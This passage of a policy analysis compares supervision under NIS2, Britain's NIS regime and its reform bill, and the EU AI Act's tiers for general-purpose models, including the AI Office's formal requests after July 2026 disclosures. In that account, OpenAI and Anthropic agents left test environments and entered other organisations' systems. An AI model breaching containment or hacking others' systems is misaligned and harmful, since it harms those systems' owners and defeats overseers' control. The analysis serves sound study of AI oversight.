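Hungary and Belgium rely heavily on private auditors, and NIS2 lets any authority order an independent audit at the company's expense. A company that chooses its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one, and the auditor has a reason to be lenient in order to keep the client.

In Gujarat, this conflict of interest had made audits unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors chosen and paid by the plants systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when true emissions were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers changed the audit market for some of the plants to give auditors an incentive to report accurately. These auditors reported more truthfully and falsely described far fewer plants as compliant. The plants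 then reduced their pollution.

The last result matters most for supervision. Once the plants could no longer count on a false report, they became cleaner as well as getting worse reports. The result also means that a country can require audits of every company and gain little if the auditors depend on the companies' goodwill.

European auditors may be more honest, particularly if they fear losing their accreditation, but their work is harder to verify. An official can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with the auditor's figure, whereas two competent people may disagree about whether a company's risk analysis is adequate. Other findings are easier to recheck, such as when company A last restored its systems from a backup. Hungary could recheck such findings in a random sample of audits, or let the authority assign the auditor while the company still paid.

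The EU's proposed security certificates would protect companies from certain audits, so a lenient assessment could do more harm than it would in a report that nobody reads.

### Testing cybersecurity audits

None of these studies concerned computer security. The Commission had no comparable experiment when it evaluated the 2016 directive, and the British reviews of cybersecurity law covered whole sets of rules without isolating the effect of audits.

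Researchers would have trouble using incidents to measure the effect of cybersecurity audits in an experiment. Suppose 5% of companies have a serious incident each year and audits reduce that to 4.55%, the same 9% reduction that the California inspections achieved for injuries. Researchers would need about 35,000 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The two groups together would include more than twice as many companies as the German NIS2 law covers.

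Another problem is that criminals may turn to unaudited companies if audited ones secure their servers. The audited group would then have fewer incidents than the unaudited group, even if the total number had not changed.

Researchers could count faults instead. If half of all companies had never tested their backups, and audits reduced the share to 40%, about 385 companies in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Somebody would have to check both groups at the end. An authority is allowed to do this with essential entities. With important entities, unless national law gave it wider powers, it would need either a trigger for each company or volunteers, who might well be more careful than other companies.

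Such a trial could also concentrate on risky companies. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a US experiment with a programme for workplaces that had two to four times the average injury rate. A cybersecurity authority could likewise list the companies it is most worried about and audit a random half of them.

### Britain's reactive regime

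The UK implemented the 2016 directive through the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, while it was still in the EU. It later decided not to adopt NIS2. Twelve regulators now enforce the 2018 regulations. One of them, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), supervises cloud services, online marketplaces and search engines reactively.

The first official review, in May 2020, was fairly positive, though the reviewers wanted faster progress and better enforcement. According to the UK government's *Proposal for legislation to improve the UK's cyber resilience* (2022), the evidence suggested that companies were improving their security faster than they would have without the regulations. But that evidence covered both operators of essential services and digital companies, so it is little help in choosing between proactive and reactive supervision.

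A second review, in 2022, revealed a serious problem with incident reporting. Companies reported only 13 incidents in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021, according to DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), an impact assessment by the UK's science and technology department. That averages fewer than four reports over three years for each of the twelve present regulators. DSIT attributed the low numbers to a narrow definition of a significant incident. Regulators never received crucial details about some high-profile attacks that the press covered. Missing reports are a bigger problem for a reactive regulator than for a proactive one, which can request information without waiting for a report.

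In January 2022 the British government proposed proactive supervision for the most critical digital companies, while the rest would stay under the reactive regime. It also wanted to cover managed service providers, companies that run other organisations' IT systems and often have privileged access to them. An attacker who breaks into a provider may reach hundreds of its clients, as the 2021 attack on the provider Kaseya showed. The government based its argument on how much damage a breach could do, much like the Commission when it argued for moving cloud providers to the upper tier. Neither had measured how many faults reactive supervision had missed.

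*Government response to the call for views* (2022), from DCMS, the digital ministry of the time, reports that 79% of those who answered the question supported the two tiers, including all those already under the regulations. The numbers were small, with at most 79 responses on supervision. Some supporters may have been power companies or hospitals, which already faced proactive supervision and stood to gain from closer checks on their suppliers.

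They were less sure how to decide which companies belonged in the upper tier. DCMS asked how effective various factors would be at picking out the most critical services:

| Factor | Very effective | Not at all effective |
|---|---|---|
| Likely consequences for national security | 50% | 6% |
| Access to customers' networks | 48% | 6% |
| How critical the customers are | 42% | 8% |
| Customers' dependence on the service | 38% | 8% |
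| Market concentration | 23% | 13% |
| Market reach | 17% | 19% |
| Financial factors | 10% | 25% |
| Scale, such as staff numbers | 8% | 37% |

NIS2 relies heavily on staff numbers and finances, the two factors that respondents favoured least. Their doubts make sense for digital services, since a company with 40 staff may administer the networks of several hospitals. Size might work better for waterworks, and it is much easier to measure than importance to national security.

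In November 2022 the government acknowledged that choosing criteria for fixed tiers could be difficult and said it was considering a more flexible assessment of each company's risk. It hoped to introduce this mainly through guidance, with the ICO identifying the most critical companies.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

On 12 November 2025, the government introduced a bill to reform the regulations. It would put managed service providers under the ICO and bring data centres and some other businesses under the rules. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers, including small ones.

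The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make proactive supervision of digital companies easier mainly by giving the ICO more information. To look for risks, the ICO could demand information from the companies and from anyone else likely to hold it. It could also penalise companies that failed to register or keep their details up to date. The ICO welcomed the move from its "current reactive approach" to proactive oversight of high-risk digital and managed service providers in its *Information Commissioner's Response to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025).

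The ICO would decide which companies needed attention, whereas under NIS2 this depends largely on sector and size. If a medium-sized IT company won a contract with a large hospital, the ICO could start checking it without waiting for a government to designate it. Small companies would stay exempt unless a regulator designated them as critical suppliers. But companies would find it harder to predict how closely the ICO would watch them. Even a low-risk provider could presumably receive a request for information without any sign of a breach.

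Reactive supervision would improve as well. Companies would have to report significant incidents that threatened their systems' security, even if the service kept running. They would give a first notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The ICO could then learn of an intrusion before the attacker had exploited it.

The ICO warned that it would need time to verify the size and risk of the companies it supervises. Some EU authorities had a similar problem, as they did not know which digital companies they were responsible for. The ICO also said that being able to recover more of its costs from companies was critical to the reform. In the 2022 consultation, only 46% of respondents supported full cost recovery, partly because others feared that regulators would enforce more often if companies paid for it. The Gujarat auditors had the opposite incentive, to find as little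 as possible. Flat annual fees would not reward the ICO for each additional inspection, but companies that were never inspected would help pay for the inspection of others.

*British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that a House of Lords committee considered the bill's security standards inadequate and urged ministers to give regulators enough resources to enforce the rules.

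The bill is not yet law. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Ministers will then have to settle much of the detail in secondary legislation. The ICO has said that several points need clarifying, including any extension of its powers to collect information that would help it decide which companies to check first.

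## How the AI Act separates systemic-risk models from other models

The AI Act places more duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models than on developers of other general-purpose models, but it gives the AI Office nearly the same powers over both. NIS2 places roughly the same duties on all the entities it covers but supervises some more closely than others. Under the AI Act, the amount of computation used to train a model mainly determines whether its developer must test it for dangerous abilities.

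### How the two tiers came about

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. Parliament and the Council later added the chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from its research service. In June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Parliament voted for duties on every "foundation model", then the usual term for general-purpose models.

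That October, Spain, which held the Council's presidency, suggested regulating models in tiers. All models would have faced transparency rules, and the most capable would also have faced independent audits and testing by outside experts. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. In December, the negotiators agreed on binding duties in two tiers, with a code of practice to fill in the details.

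The final Act leaves out most of the proposed outside vetting. Article 55 makes the provider responsible for evaluating its own model, and a recital lets it choose between internal and independent testers "as appropriate". The AI Office may appoint independent experts to examine a model but does not have to. The upper tier therefore lacks the regular compulsory audits found in Hungary's version of NIS2.

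### The 10²⁵ threshold

A model has "high-impact capabilities" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This is hard to measure, so the Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations. The lower tier therefore covers roughly a hundredfold range of training computation.

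Developers can estimate where they fall before they start. Training a typical language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Suppose companies C and D each train a model on 20 trillion tokens:

| | Parameters | Calculation | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company C | 300 billion | 6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
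| Company D | 40 billion | 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |

C is above the threshold, and D is at about half of it.

C must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, C may well have to notify the Commission before training is complete. If it fails to do so, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

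When it notifies the Commission, C may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. C bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the upper tier if the Commission is not persuaded. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm summary, explains that such arguments must rest on the model's capabilities. A developer might succeed if its training run went badly and the model performed far below the best models.

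*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not enough for a model to be classified as a systemic-risk model, because the Act defines systemic risk separately. Article 52 supports this reading, since a provider can concede that its model meets the capability condition and still dispute that it poses systemic risk.

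The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on criteria that include its size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that this power could cover ESM3, a protein-design model whose training took 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, which is debatable because it generates proteins instead of ordinary language.

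A provider may ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. Providers of other models have no comparable duty to notify anyone, so the AI Office may not know who all of them are. The same lack of information hampered supervision of digital services under the first NIS Directive, although model providers are easier to find because they must publish a summary of their training content.

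### Pressure to raise the threshold

The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act consolidated on 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments. The Commission can change it by adopting a delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block.

Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reported that independent experts who had helped write the risk-related parts of the code of practice also called for an increase. According to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), in February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year but gave less priority to work on the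 criteria for systemic risk. By April 2026 it had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

The argument for raising the compute threshold is that the upper tier is meant for the most advanced models. A fixed threshold covers more ordinary models each year, and the AI Office then has to divide its staff among them. The argument against raising it is that a model that could help someone attack a hospital's network in 2024 does not become harmless because a better one appears in 2026, even though the Act defines high capability relative to the most advanced models.

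A higher computation threshold would also miss capable models that need little computation to train. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a warning that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less computation. Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks to the test, though a company can predict a model's training computation much more easily than its benchmark scores.

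Raising the threshold would have a different effect from the EU's plan to move smaller companies down a tier under NIS2. Under that plan, electricity company A would keep its security duties but no longer face unprompted checks. If the threshold rose above C's 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and the Commission did not designate C's model individually, C would no longer have to test the model and reduce its risks, but the AI Office could still demand its documents without any sign of a breach.

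### What each provider must do

| Duty | All general-purpose models | Systemic-risk models only |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Yes, with an open-source exemption | No exemption |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes, with an open-source exemption | No exemption |
| Copyright policy | Yes | |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | | Yes |
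| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity | | Yes |

Adversarial testing means trying to make a model misbehave, for example by tricking it into giving instructions for a weapon. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a chart by the law firm Hogan Lovells, shows that providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The duties start when a provider places a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets this broadly to include downloads, access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), and internal use that is essential to a service for others. So a company can't avoid the rules simply by keeping its model on its own servers and selling the results.

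Providers of models without systemic risk must keep technical documentation but have to give it to the AI Office only on request. They have no duty to report incidents. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lists incident reports and cybersecurity among the duties of all providers, but the Act's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu places both in Article 55, which applies only to systemic-risk models.

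This differs greatly from NIS2, which requires both tiers to report significant incidents. If customers of company D used its model to run a fraud, these rules would not require D to tell the AI Office. The office would have to ask D or find out from somebody else.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice send

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers, while the safety and security chapter concerns only providers of systemic-risk models. Providers of systemic-risk models who do not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance".

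The safety chapter sets a timetable for what signatories give the AI Office:

| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework, the company's general procedure for managing systemic risks | Within five business days of completing it, which must happen within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model |
| Model Report, the risk assessment and safeguards for a particular model | By launch, or up to 15 business days later if the company sends an interim report at launch |
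| Updated Model Report | At least every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Final report of the incident | Within 60 days of resolving it |

A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of its model, and ten days to report a death.

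In the framework, a company must define measurable levels of risk and say when it would consider a risk unacceptable. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the code for giving too little guidance on how to put these requirements into practice. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies must also describe who is responsible for managing the risks. That report distinguishes four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is effective.

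The code also restores some of the outside vetting considered in the 2023 negotiations. Signatories must have independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. But the AI Office does not have to approve the results. C may launch its model on the day it submits the Model Report, before any official has read the report.

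Signatories to the code of practice that provide systemic-risk models send documents to the AI Office whether or not anything has gone wrong. This makes their supervision partly proactive, much like the routine submissions that Luxembourg's regulator expects from essential entities under NIS2. For other general-purpose models, the provider keeps the code's documentation form until the office requests it.

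Signing does not give a provider immunity. The European Parliament notes that only compliance with harmonised standards (the EU's official technical standards) creates a legal presumption that a provider meets its duties. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

### From a complaint to a fine

Articles 89 to 93 let the AI Office monitor, investigate and correct providers, and Article 101 covers fines. A separate procedural regulation from 2026 adds detail.

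| Article | Power or procedure | Other general-purpose models | Systemic-risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | Monitoring, and complaints from companies that build on the model | Yes | Yes |
| 90 | Qualified alerts | Yes | Yes |
| 91 | Requests for documents and information | Yes | Yes |
| 92 | Evaluation to check compliance | If the information is insufficient | If the information is insufficient |
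| 92 | Evaluation to investigate systemic risks | **No** | Yes |
| 93 | Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | Yes | Yes |
| 93 | Measures to reduce a systemic risk | Only after an evaluation, and unlikely | Only after an evaluation |
| 93 | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes | Yes |
| 93 | Making a provider's promises to reduce a systemic risk binding | **No** | Yes |
| 101 | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes | Yes |

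Monitoring under Article 89 includes checking whether providers follow a code they have signed, according to ai-act-law.eu. A company that builds a chatbot on D's model can complain if D withholds the documentation it needs, but the company must give its name and explain which rule it thinks D has broken. The Commission has a separate tool for anonymous tips from people who work with providers, such as employees. National authorities can also ask the Commission to enforce the rules, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter.

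The scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts, can send the AI Office a qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the upper tier, so it can also send alerts about lower-tier models. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), at least a simple majority of the panel must agree, which is 31 members if the panel has 60. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act or close it.

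An alert is much harder to produce than a trigger under NIS2, for which one former employee's email may be enough. But the AI Office can investigate without an alert, so the difference matters less than it otherwise would.

The Commission can demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The panel can ask the Commission to do so if a third of the panel's members agree. Before the Commission makes a demand, the AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

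The power to evaluate a model goes further, but the AI Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office can use this power when information is insufficient or when the panel has issued an alert. The second condition is too narrow, because Article 92 allows the office to investigate a systemic-risk model "in particular following" an alert, which means it can also do so without one.

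If a provider falls short, the Commission can require changes under Article 93. The European Commission's *Article 93* page shows that the power to require compliance refers to Articles 53 and 54 (documentation, copyright and the EU representative) but not to Article 55, which covers safety testing. So the Commission can require C to write a copyright policy, but the article gives it no equally direct power to make C run the safety tests it skipped. The Commission could still evaluate the model itself and require C to reduce a serious systemic risk, or fine C for skipping the tests. It could also restrict or withdraw the model "where necessary and appropriate".

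The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must first let the provider respond to preliminary findings. Grounds for a fine include breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model and ignoring a required measure. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for failures to provide information or access, but Article 101, as reproduced by the European Commission, sets a ceiling of 3% or €15 million for all grounds.

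The percentage exceeds the fixed sum when turnover is above €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03), the same threshold as in both tiers of NIS2. D has the same ceiling as C but is less exposed to fines because it has fewer duties to breach.

### What each law varies

Suppose neither C nor D has tested whether its model can help criminals write malicious software. C has probably breached Article 55, but D has not, because the duty to evaluate does not apply to it. The AI Office can request D's technical documentation and learn from it that D ran no such tests, but it cannot fine D for the omission. If D's model looks dangerous enough, the Commission's main option is to designate it as a systemic-risk model, and D would then have to evaluate it.

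Electricity companies A and B both broke the law by never testing their backups, but the authority could not ask B about its backups without a sign that B had broken the law. A lower-tier company's fault may therefore be illegal under NIS2 but hidden from the authority. Under the AI Act, the AI Office may be able to see a weakness in a lower-tier model but have no rule to enforce against it.

If the fault is a missing copyright policy, C and D would be treated the same way. Both would be in breach, and the AI Office could ask either of them for the policy, require it to write one and seek a fine up to the same ceiling.

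### Neither scheduled inspections nor a ban on unprompted checks

Articles 89 to 93 do not require the AI Office to inspect any provider at set intervals. They consistently use "may", so the office could probably go years without inspecting a provider and still comply with them. The six-monthly Model Reports are the closest thing to a schedule, but the requirement applies to companies that have signed the code, and the AI Office has no deadline for examining the reports.

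The Act does not appear to ban proactive checks, but a provider's lawyer could argue that the Commission needs an alert first, because Article 90 lets it use its powers "upon such qualified alert". That reading is hard to reconcile with Article 91, which does not mention alerts, or with the words "in particular" in Article 92. A provider could also point out that the Commission may demand additional information only if it is "necessary" for assessing compliance. This limits what the Commission can ask for, but it can still need information to assess a provider that nobody suspects.

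The AI Office could not pick 20 lower-tier models at random and start testing them, because it would first have to request information from each provider and find it insufficient. This condition still differs from a trigger under NIS2, because it depends on how fully the provider answers the office's questions. An honest company with vague paperwork could therefore face an evaluation, and the office could not use this ground to evaluate a company whose documents answered its questions fully. The office could test a random sample of systemic-risk models without this step, provided that it was investigating systemic risks and had consulted the Board.

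The law therefore leaves the AI Office to decide how proactive to be. Christoph suggested that the office could begin by asking every signatory of the code to show how it was keeping its commitments, or wait for a specific failure. The Commission prefers informal talks with providers and may use its formal powers where talks are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The Commission can change this policy without amending the Act. By November 2026 it had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models had breached containment, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

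## How the AI Office has supervised model providers since August 2025

The AI Office questions providers of advanced models without waiting for a sign of a breach, mostly in informal talks that the AI Act does not require. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to send them. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Those incidents make it hard to tell how the office would have used its new powers if nothing had gone wrong.

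### A year without powers

From 2 August 2025, providers had to comply with the Act's duties, but the AI Office could not fine them or compel them to answer questions. Providers of models already on the market before that date generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor.

The office spent much of the year on technical compliance dialogues, which aim to improve how a provider assesses and reduces systemic risks. The European Commission calls them "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and expected to intensify them once it had formal powers. In Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU describes the office's approach in that period as "very cooperative".

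These dialogues are proactive supervision in the NIS2 sense, because the office can discuss a company's safety practices with it even when nothing suggests a breach. But they depend on the Commission's policy. The Act's "structured dialogue" is optional, and no article requires the office to talk to every provider, or to any of them regularly. Belgian law, by contrast, requires the country's authority to assess essential entities regularly.

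Until August 2026 the dialogues also depended on the providers' goodwill, because the Commission could ask for access to models but not require it. In May, the Commission wanted to understand the cybersecurity risks of the newest models, including Anthropic's Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said OpenAI was "proactively offering" access to its model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage, according to the US broadcaster KFGO. The same spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

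The Commission had planned to fill the gap with qualified alerts from its scientific panel. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel to monitor models until August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026, so for about ten of the twelve months nobody could send an alert.

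### How signing the code affects supervision

In its guidelines, the Commission promises to place more trust in companies that sign the Code of Practice. Christoph notes that other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. By May 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the code, and Meta was the most prominent developer that had not.

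A practical reason for the difference is that signatories with systemic-risk models already send the office their safety frameworks and Model Reports, so it has less to ask them. A company that complies in some other way has to explain how.

A provider can therefore partly choose how closely the office supervises it, unlike an electricity company under NIS2. If the office asked signatories fewer questions even when their reports were vague, careless companies would have a good reason to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed before the incidents, so a signature is at best weak evidence that a company has its models under control.

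### What changed on 2 August 2026

From 2 August the Commission could use its formal powers, from demands for information to fines.

The office also launched channels for complaints and whistleblowers to support enforcement, and promised to treat the information confidentially, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose subjects include model testing, as its lead scientific adviser.

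### How far an evaluation can go

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules for evaluating models and for proceedings that may end in a fine. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

When the Commission demands access to a model, it must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can include:

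- the model's source code and its weights (the numbers that training has adjusted)
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it
- every level of access that the provider's own employees have

The Commission can therefore ask to run company C's model without the filters that customers encounter, if the company's engineers can do so. A test through the public product may show only how well the filters work.

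The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, where necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A company that could read the test questions might train its model to pass them, or at least learn which dangers the officials were looking for.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. It can choose them from a list that it draws up after an open call, or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contracts with this or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object in writing but does not choose the evaluator, which avoids the main weakness of the audit market in Gujarat, where firms chose their own auditors.

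Finding such experts may be difficult. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller than the office's own staff, and many people who can test advanced models presumably learned how by working for the companies that make them. Under the regulation, the Commission must consider a recent contract but need not reject the expert because of it.

### Urgent measures and the provider's rights

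The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds on a first examination that the provider appears to have infringed the Act.

That second condition limits the Commission's power over the lower tier. Company D has no duty to test its model, so the Commission could not block the model merely because it looked dangerous and D had run no tests.

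The Commission can demand documents or evaluate a model without opening proceedings. It opens them when it is considering a fine. Most of the provider's rights under the regulation start later, when the provider receives the preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing and may see the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed.

The full file normally goes only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who are not allowed to share its contents with the provider. This would protect, for example, a customer that had included its own source code in a complaint about a model. But the provider's engineers, who know the model best, might never see some of the evidence about it.

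If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case with a formal decision. It can reopen the case if the information it relied on was misleading, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### The August requests

According to Mätzler, the first formal requests were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Borak (2026) reported two days later, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

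Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv in an interview that the Commission had contacted developers about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A missing summary is a publicly visible sign of a breach, so an authority under NIS2 could have sent a comparable request to an important entity.

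In its safety questions, the Commission required some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety recommendations and how they monitored the way their models were used after release. Virkkunen did not say that each company receiving these questions was under suspicion. The incidents in July may well have influenced the topics, but for a company with no incident of its own, the questions were proactive supervision.

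Virkkunen also said that the Commission had not sent the request to every provider, because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them in the preceding months. Informal talks can therefore spare a company a formal request, which saves work on both sides. But outsiders cannot see what the office asked in those talks or how good the answers were.

If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one, and the company risks a fine only if it fails to answer that one too, according to Euractiv.

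### From disclosure to a possible investigation

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public. Officials confirmed this on 31 July and said they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally", according to the Reuters report *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* by Foo.

In October, Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had received requests, as had several Chinese companies (Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026)). The two had first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission had announced that it would hold talks before using its formal powers.

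It is less clear when the two companies received the first formal request. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, dates the requests to October. But in a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same topics as the August requests. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have received the general questions in August, along with other developers, and specific questions about the incidents later.

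The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October and then contributed its own questions. The European Commission asked the companies about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

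On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, as Stanciuc recounts.

If the AI Office opened a case, a fine would be closer but still not imminent. Christoph compares the office's position with the Commission's early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

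### Does the Act cover tests before release?

A fine would require a breach of the Act, and there may not have been one, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. One of the incidents therefore fell into a "murky area" for enforcement, according to a New York Times analysis summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such tests.

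People familiar with the Commission's plans, however, told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission lists loss of control among the risks that providers of systemic-risk models must address. On this view, a company that runs a powerful agent in a poorly isolated test environment has assessed that risk badly, whatever the model's stage of development.

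Whether the exemption for research before release applies may depend largely on whether the model was already on the market. If a company is testing a model it already sells, the duties in Article 55 apply to that model, and the company would have difficulty presenting a new test as research before release. The exemption fits an unreleased model much better.

Even then, the Act covers some of what happens before a launch. Company C may have to notify the Commission while still training its model, and a signatory of the code must complete its safety framework soon after notifying. The Commission could argue that this early work would make little sense if the risks of testing did not count. A provider's lawyer could answer that the notification rule is a specific exception, and that the duty to reduce risks still begins when the model reaches the market.

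The lawyer's reading follows the wording of the exemption more closely, at least for unreleased models. But it would leave a large gap, because an unreleased agent can still break into someone else's network. The Commission can ask questions before deciding whether that reading is right, since it needs to know which model a company was testing, and when, to tell whether the Act applied. It would have to decide before imposing a fine or ordering interim measures.

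### Did the office wait for an incident?

OpenAI and Anthropic were in the upper tier, had signed the code and were already in contact with the AI Office, but they came under formal scrutiny only after they disclosed the incidents. This looks like reactive supervision, but the sequence does not establish it, because the companies disclosed the incidents in July and the office had no power to send formal requests until August.

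The incidents show that informal talks were not enough to prevent such failures. The public record does not show whether officials had asked how well the test environments were sealed. If they had not, they missed a question they could have asked without evidence of a problem. Otherwise, they either received reassuring answers or could not check the answers they got. The requests Virkkunen described in October did cover whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

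The outcome also affects what other companies will disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents and may now face investigations, while a competitor that kept quiet about a similar incident would face none. They are the only two companies that the Commission has announced it is asking about every breach of containment. If it asked all providers of systemic-risk models the same question, keeping quiet would become riskier, because a provider can be fined for a false answer alone.

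Evaluating a systemic-risk model whose provider has reported nothing unusual would be a clearer test of proactive supervision. The AI Office has had the power to do this since August.

### Forty people

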